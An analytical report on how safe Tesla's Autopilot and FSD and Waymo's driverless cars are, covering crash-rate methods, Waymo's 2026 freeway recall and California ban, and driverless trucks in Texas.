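In January 2023, Tesla revised its past rates, saying it had found double-counted crashes and events in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot (with and without active safety features). Goodall (2023), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that the merged rate was close to the old rate for cars without those features. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 with active safety features and 102.2 without, and the merged rate was 101.6.

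If the underlying crashes and miles had stayed the same, active safety features would have been on for only about 1% of those miles. That is implausible because automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. Goodall suggests that Tesla may have left out some of the data for cars with active safety features, but could not establish the cause.

The change raised Autopilot's reported advantage over other Tesla driving in that quarter from 51% to 79%. According to Collision Repair Mag, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it for the third quarter of 2025, a crash rate 84% lower with Autopilot. With Goodall's road shares and value of R, the rate would still be about 75% lower. Road type alone therefore cannot explain Tesla's newer claim, and the definition of the comparison group matters more.

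Tesla's FSD figures address the road-type problem directly by comparing driving within each class of road. EVwire, a trade site, lists the reductions that Tesla reports for major collisions in North America in 2025, relative to manually driven Teslas with active safety features:

| Road class | Major collisions per mile with FSD |
|---|---|
| Highway | 44.7% lower |
| Arterial | 68.8% lower |
| Urban collector | 49.6% lower |
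| Local street | 40.3% lower |

Tesla says that its comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that they are observational associations rather than causal estimates. If drivers turn FSD off in heavy rain or near roadworks, the manual miles on the same highways will be driven in harder conditions.

Tesla's European figures have the same weakness. According to EVwire (2026), FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles from April 10 to July 26, 2026, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 266.8 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had 8.6 collisions, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 5,000. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, but easier driving conditions might.

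In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, questions Tesla's road classes. In Tesla's baseline, manually driven cars have 2.97 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. Koopman contrasts this with NHTSA's finding that death rates are 1.92 times higher on rural roads. That comparison is weak because the two ratios use different road categories and outcomes. Tesla's ratio is also only slightly above the top of Scanlon and colleagues' range. Koopman's stronger point is that it would be unfair to compare FSD on freeways with manual driving on undivided rural routes, and Tesla has not given enough detail to rule out such a mismatch.

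Some of the senators' other objections apply only to Tesla's comparisons with the average US vehicle. Those comparisons match airbag crashes in Teslas with the broader category of crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, and they compare new cars with a much older national fleet. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids both problems.

Two other objections apply to every comparison. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within 5 seconds of impact, whereas the federal window is 30 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in 5 seconds and more than half a mile in 30. If FSD drifts toward a closed lane and the driver takes over 8 seconds before hitting a barrier, Tesla counts the crash as manual, which lowers the FSD rate and raises the rate it is compared with. Tesla also relies on cars to transmit crash reports, so it can miss crashes that destroy the transmitter,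 which are more likely to be severe and therefore to happen at highway speeds.

The Office of Senator Markey asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage, road type and the methods behind their public safety claims. It also asked whether the agency had ever checked Tesla's statistics, and requested an answer by July 6, 2026.

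## Driverless vehicles: the street record and the first freeway service

Waymo publishes more data that outsiders can check than Tesla does, including a list of its driverless crashes with dates and locations, and its mileage by city and map cell. By June 2026 its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets. Waymo has not published a separate crash rate for freeways. In November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones.

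### The street record

Waymo's advantage over human drivers has held up as the fleet has grown. At 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark. In 2025 they repeated the analysis at 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and divided the crashes into 11 types. According to Jang's summary, crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo applies the same method on its website, where the figures now run to June 2026:

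| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 436 | about 79 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% lower |

The expected numbers come from the human benchmark reweighted to Waymo's neighborhoods, which covers surface streets only.

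Because the 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, chance alone would allow a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Crashes are also counted differently for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo starts with crashes that it reported to NHTSA as "Serious" or "Fatality", requests the police reports, and counts a crash if the officer recorded a serious injury or a death. If no report arrives in time, Waymo lists the outcome as unknown. Waymo would not check the police report for a crash it had reported with severity "Unknown", which is how it first reported the Interstate 10 crash of May 2024. For human drivers, the officer's grade is enough for a crash to count. If three Waymo crashes were missed, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

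Waymo's advantage varies from city to city, mainly because the human benchmark does:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
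| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |

Waymo's cars injure people slightly more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their reduction relative to human drivers is much larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Either the software handles difficult streets almost as well as easy ones, or the San Francisco benchmark is too high. In the study by Chen and colleagues, reweighting that benchmark to match the neighborhoods where Waymo drives raised it by 38%. Removing an adjustment of that size would still leave Waymo's rate 86% below the benchmark.

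In its release notes, Waymo (2025) describes two changes it made to its method in October 2024, one unfavorable to its own results and one favorable. At least one followed comments from outside readers. Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its injury total. It also adopted the reweighted benchmark, which raised the human injury rate by 29%. The unadjusted comparison is still in the download files.

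The fleet's crash rate has also fallen. Waymo reported 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026 the total was 79 in 271.3 million miles, so the last 200 million miles had 45 crashes, or 0.22 per million. Expansion into new cities cannot explain the drop, because no city's rate over the whole period is above 0.32. The software may have improved, or the cars may have moved to easier routes within each city. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, so its published results do not separate the two. If the totals include freeway miles, those could also have lowered the rate.

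Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because they do not depend on what companies tell NHTSA or what human drivers tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over about 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than average, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures mostly cover crashes for which Waymo was responsible, because a driver who runs into the back of a Waymo would seldom have a successful claim against it. The IIHS study, which Waymo did not run, found 81% fewer injury crashes on streets.

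### Rear-end crashes fell least

Waymo's breakdown by type shows where the reduction comes from. A dash means that Waymo lists no figure:

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference | Airbag crashes expected | Waymo's airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower | 241 | 12 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% lower | 57 | 34 |
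| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower | – | – |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower | 54 | 0 |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% lower | 23 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower | – | – |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% lower | 30 | 19 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% lower | – | – |
| Head-on | – | – | – | 13 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's. Without them, Waymo's injury crashes would be 89% below the benchmark. The rear-end row includes both crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead and crashes in which another car hit the Waymo, but the IIHS study suggests that in nearly all of the remaining ones, another car hit the Waymo. The reductions in airbag crashes are smallest for rear-end, secondary and head-on crashes, the three types in which another driver's mistake most often endangers the Waymo. For secondary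 and head-on crashes, the difference could be due to chance.

Waymo also reports that airbags deployed in its own vehicles 95% less often than in the benchmark, a larger reduction than the 82% for airbags in any vehicle. Front airbags respond to frontal impacts, so when a car runs into the back of a Waymo, the airbags that deploy are usually the other car's. The larger reduction therefore does not necessarily mean that Waymo's passengers are better protected.

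Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided, and freeways have hardly any intersections. Scanlon and colleagues found that about half of police-reported freeway crashes are rear-end collisions, the type on which Waymo improves least. One mix within their ranges is 50% rear-end, 27% side contact, 13% secondary, 9% single-vehicle and 1% pedestrian. If Waymo's reductions by type carried over unchanged to that mix, its fleet would have about 63% fewer crashes than human drivers on freeways, compared with 82% fewer on streets. The estimate is rough because it applies reductions in injury crashes to a mix of police-reported ones, and because closing speeds are higher on freeways.

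Driverless vehicles' tendency to stop before a collision helps on city streets but could also do harm on freeways. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless vehicle was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. For vehicles hit while crossing an intersection, the shares were 20% and 0.4%. On a city street, a car that has stopped when another vehicle cuts into its path is hit less hard than one still moving, but a car stopped in a freeway lane is in the way of traffic doing 65 mph.

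### Whether the totals include freeway miles

Waymo's published material is unclear on whether its 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. In one answer on its website, the company says it has limited freeway miles and so focuses on surface streets only. In another, it says the analysis includes all crashes of its driverless cars. The download files list mileage by city and map cell, but not by road type. A cell that contains a freeway nearly always contains streets as well, so readers cannot separate freeway miles from street miles.

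The direction of any bias depends on what Waymo counted, because human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways than on the streets that make up the benchmark. The last column assumes that 10% of the miles were on freeways:

| Freeway driving in Waymo's totals | Effect on the 82% | Corrected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither miles nor crashes | None | 82% |
| Both miles and crashes | Makes Waymo look slightly better | about 81% |
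| Miles but not crashes | Makes Waymo look better | about 80% |
| Crashes but not miles | Makes Waymo look worse | above 82% |

The second row uses the largest gap that Scanlon and colleagues found between human injury-crash rates on streets and freeways, a factor of 2.8. A ten percent freeway share is probably too high, since Waymo opened freeway service to the public only in November 2025 and paused it in May 2026. The street result therefore holds whichever way Waymo counted. The public data are not sufficient to calculate a separate freeway rate.

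Anyone can already count the freeway crashes needed for that rate. Waymo's crash list gives each crash's location and marks whether it led to a police report, an injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. A reader can pick out the freeway crashes and sort them by severity, which would also show whether Waymo includes them in its totals. The federal files are less useful because NHTSA removes the addresses. The 59 highway or freeway crashes that Li and colleagues found in those files predate Waymo's public freeway service. A newer count would include cases like the April 2026 crash in Los Angeles, in which a car hit a Waymo that had stopped for a freeway queue. The freeway mileage is still missing, but Waymo says it will separate the two road types once it has enough miles for a statistical comparison.

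### Freeway service from November 2025 to November 2026

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. A year later it offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Its other cities had street service only.

In April and May 2026, robotaxis in Phoenix and the Bay Area drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway service in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had repeatedly failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported, citing NHTSA's recall notice. Waymo's federal recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according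 to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The first freeway service lasted a little over three months. By July 29 the cars were returning to freeways, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

On November 5, three driverless Waymos entered an active closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, usually so crews can deal with a hazard ahead. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

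On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On the same day Waymo stopped selling freeway rides everywhere, including in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the DMV has no authority. It continued street service and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The order became public on November 17.

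For the DMV to lift the restriction, Waymo has to show that its driverless system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. As of November 18, the agency had given no date for a decision.

### A hazard without a crash

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations pose "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars keep entering zones where people and equipment are at work. It considers the November incursion part of a pattern that Waymo's earlier fixes had not ended. Waymo, however, calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says that the recent construction-zone encounters on U.S. 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

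The two factual claims are compatible. The number of workers a fleet hits depends on how often its cars enter work zones and how likely they are to hit someone each time. If the cars have entered only a few times, that chance can be high even though nobody has been hit. For example, a fleet with a 21% chance of hitting someone per entry would still get through 13 entries without hitting anyone about one time in twenty. With a 5% chance, it would do so about half the time.

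The problem would take far too long to show up in ordinary crash statistics. Scanlon and colleagues' figures allow at most about 3 fatal pedestrian crashes per billion freeway miles for human drivers. If that is the rate and 1% of the victims are road workers, human drivers would kill a road worker about once in 34 billion miles. A fleet 100 times worse would do so about once in 340 million miles, which is more than Waymo has driven on all roads combined. That fleet could still have an excellent overall crash rate, because work zones are a tiny part of its driving.

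Shared software makes the case more serious than a similar number of human errors would be. One person driving past a ramp-closure sign at night does not make other drivers more likely to do it, but a software fault that causes one robotaxi to do it may cause every car running that software to do the same at that closure. Three of Waymo's cars entered the closure on November 5. Incursions will also tend to increase with the size of the fleet until the company fixes the fault. Waymo stopped freeway rides in four states when only one had ordered it to, which is consistent with this reasoning, since the cars in Phoenix and Austin presumably run much the same software.

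Waymo's argument is stronger when its cars are compared with human drivers, because the DMV has not shown that they enter closed lanes more often than people do. People also enter closed lanes, sometimes drunk and at high speed, and an entry that ends without a crash usually leaves no record. Entries per closure encountered would be a better measure for this comparison than entries per mile, and Waymo's logs should contain the number of closures. Thirteen entries in 50 closures would be alarming, but 13 in 50,000 might be better than human drivers manage.

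Simulation can provide evidence sooner than accumulating miles on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because such tests draw on crashes that people have had, they can show that software avoids human mistakes, but they are unlikely to reveal a mistake that only the software makes, such as treating a closed ramp as open.

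By the formula that Scanlon and colleagues used, detecting a 63% reduction takes enough miles for human drivers to have about 15 crashes. For injury crashes on freeways, that is roughly 6 million miles at Atlanta's human crash rate and 22 million at Phoenix's. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, a tenth of them on freeways, would need between four months and a year to cover that distance. A reduction in injury crashes could therefore be detected fairly soon after service resumes, but detecting a reduction in deaths would take billions of miles.

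California would have had to wait until cars hit people if it had required a significant difference in crash rates before acting. Waymo could not use California data to show such a difference before the freeways reopen, because the order forbids the driverless miles needed to measure it. The DMV's conditions instead concern how the cars behave around closures and emergency vehicles, which Waymo can demonstrate on test tracks and with specialists behind the wheel.

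The ban also has a downside, though probably a small one. Passengers who would have taken a driverless freeway trip may now go by street in a Waymo or by freeway with a human driver. Human drivers have between 0.7 and 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles, depending on the city. If Waymo's cars had 63% fewer, their freeway rate would be between 0.3 and 0.9, compared with their actual rate of 0.67 on streets. Taking a Waymo by street instead could therefore raise or lower a passenger's risk, while switching to a human driver on the freeway would raise it.

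### Driverless trucks in Texas

Driverless trucks run mainly on freeways, and a truck does much more damage than a car. The self-driving truck company Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one driving in spring 2025, and by October it had reported about 100,000 driverless miles. Nationally, a large truck with a human driver is in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so a clean record over 100,000 miles is almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. Showing a 75% reduction in the fatal crash rate would take about 600 million miles.

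The effect of mass follows from the delta-v formula for two vehicles that stick together. The table shows what happens to a 4,800-pound car when another vehicle runs into the back of it with a closing speed of 40 mph, using Wang's curve for rear-end crashes:

| Striking vehicle | Car's delta-v | Chance of moderate or worse injury, per occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Car of the same weight | 20 mph | 4% |
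| Empty tractor-trailer, 35,000 pounds | 35 mph | 28% |
| Loaded tractor-trailer, 80,000 pounds | 38 mph | 36% |

An empty truck is barely better for the car, because it still weighs seven times as much. The result is the same when the car hits the back of the truck, except that the car may slide under the trailer. The bumper and crumple zone then give little protection, and the injuries can be far worse than expected from delta-v, as in the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston.

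Mass also changes who benefits from removing the driver. When an empty robotaxi crashes, the person who would have been in it avoids injury. In crashes between a heavy truck and a car, the truck driver rarely dies, so an empty cab prevents few deaths. Nearly all of the benefit must come from avoiding crashes, and braking early matters most. Each mile per hour that a loaded truck slows before hitting a car reduces the car's delta-v by 0.94 mph, compared with 0.5 mph when the striking vehicle is another car.

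These trucks are harder to pick out in the federal file than robotaxis. In May 2025, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat, although the software still drives. Counting only trips with an empty driver's seat would leave out the trips with an observer, and including every ADS truck would mix them with trips on which a test driver was ready to take over.
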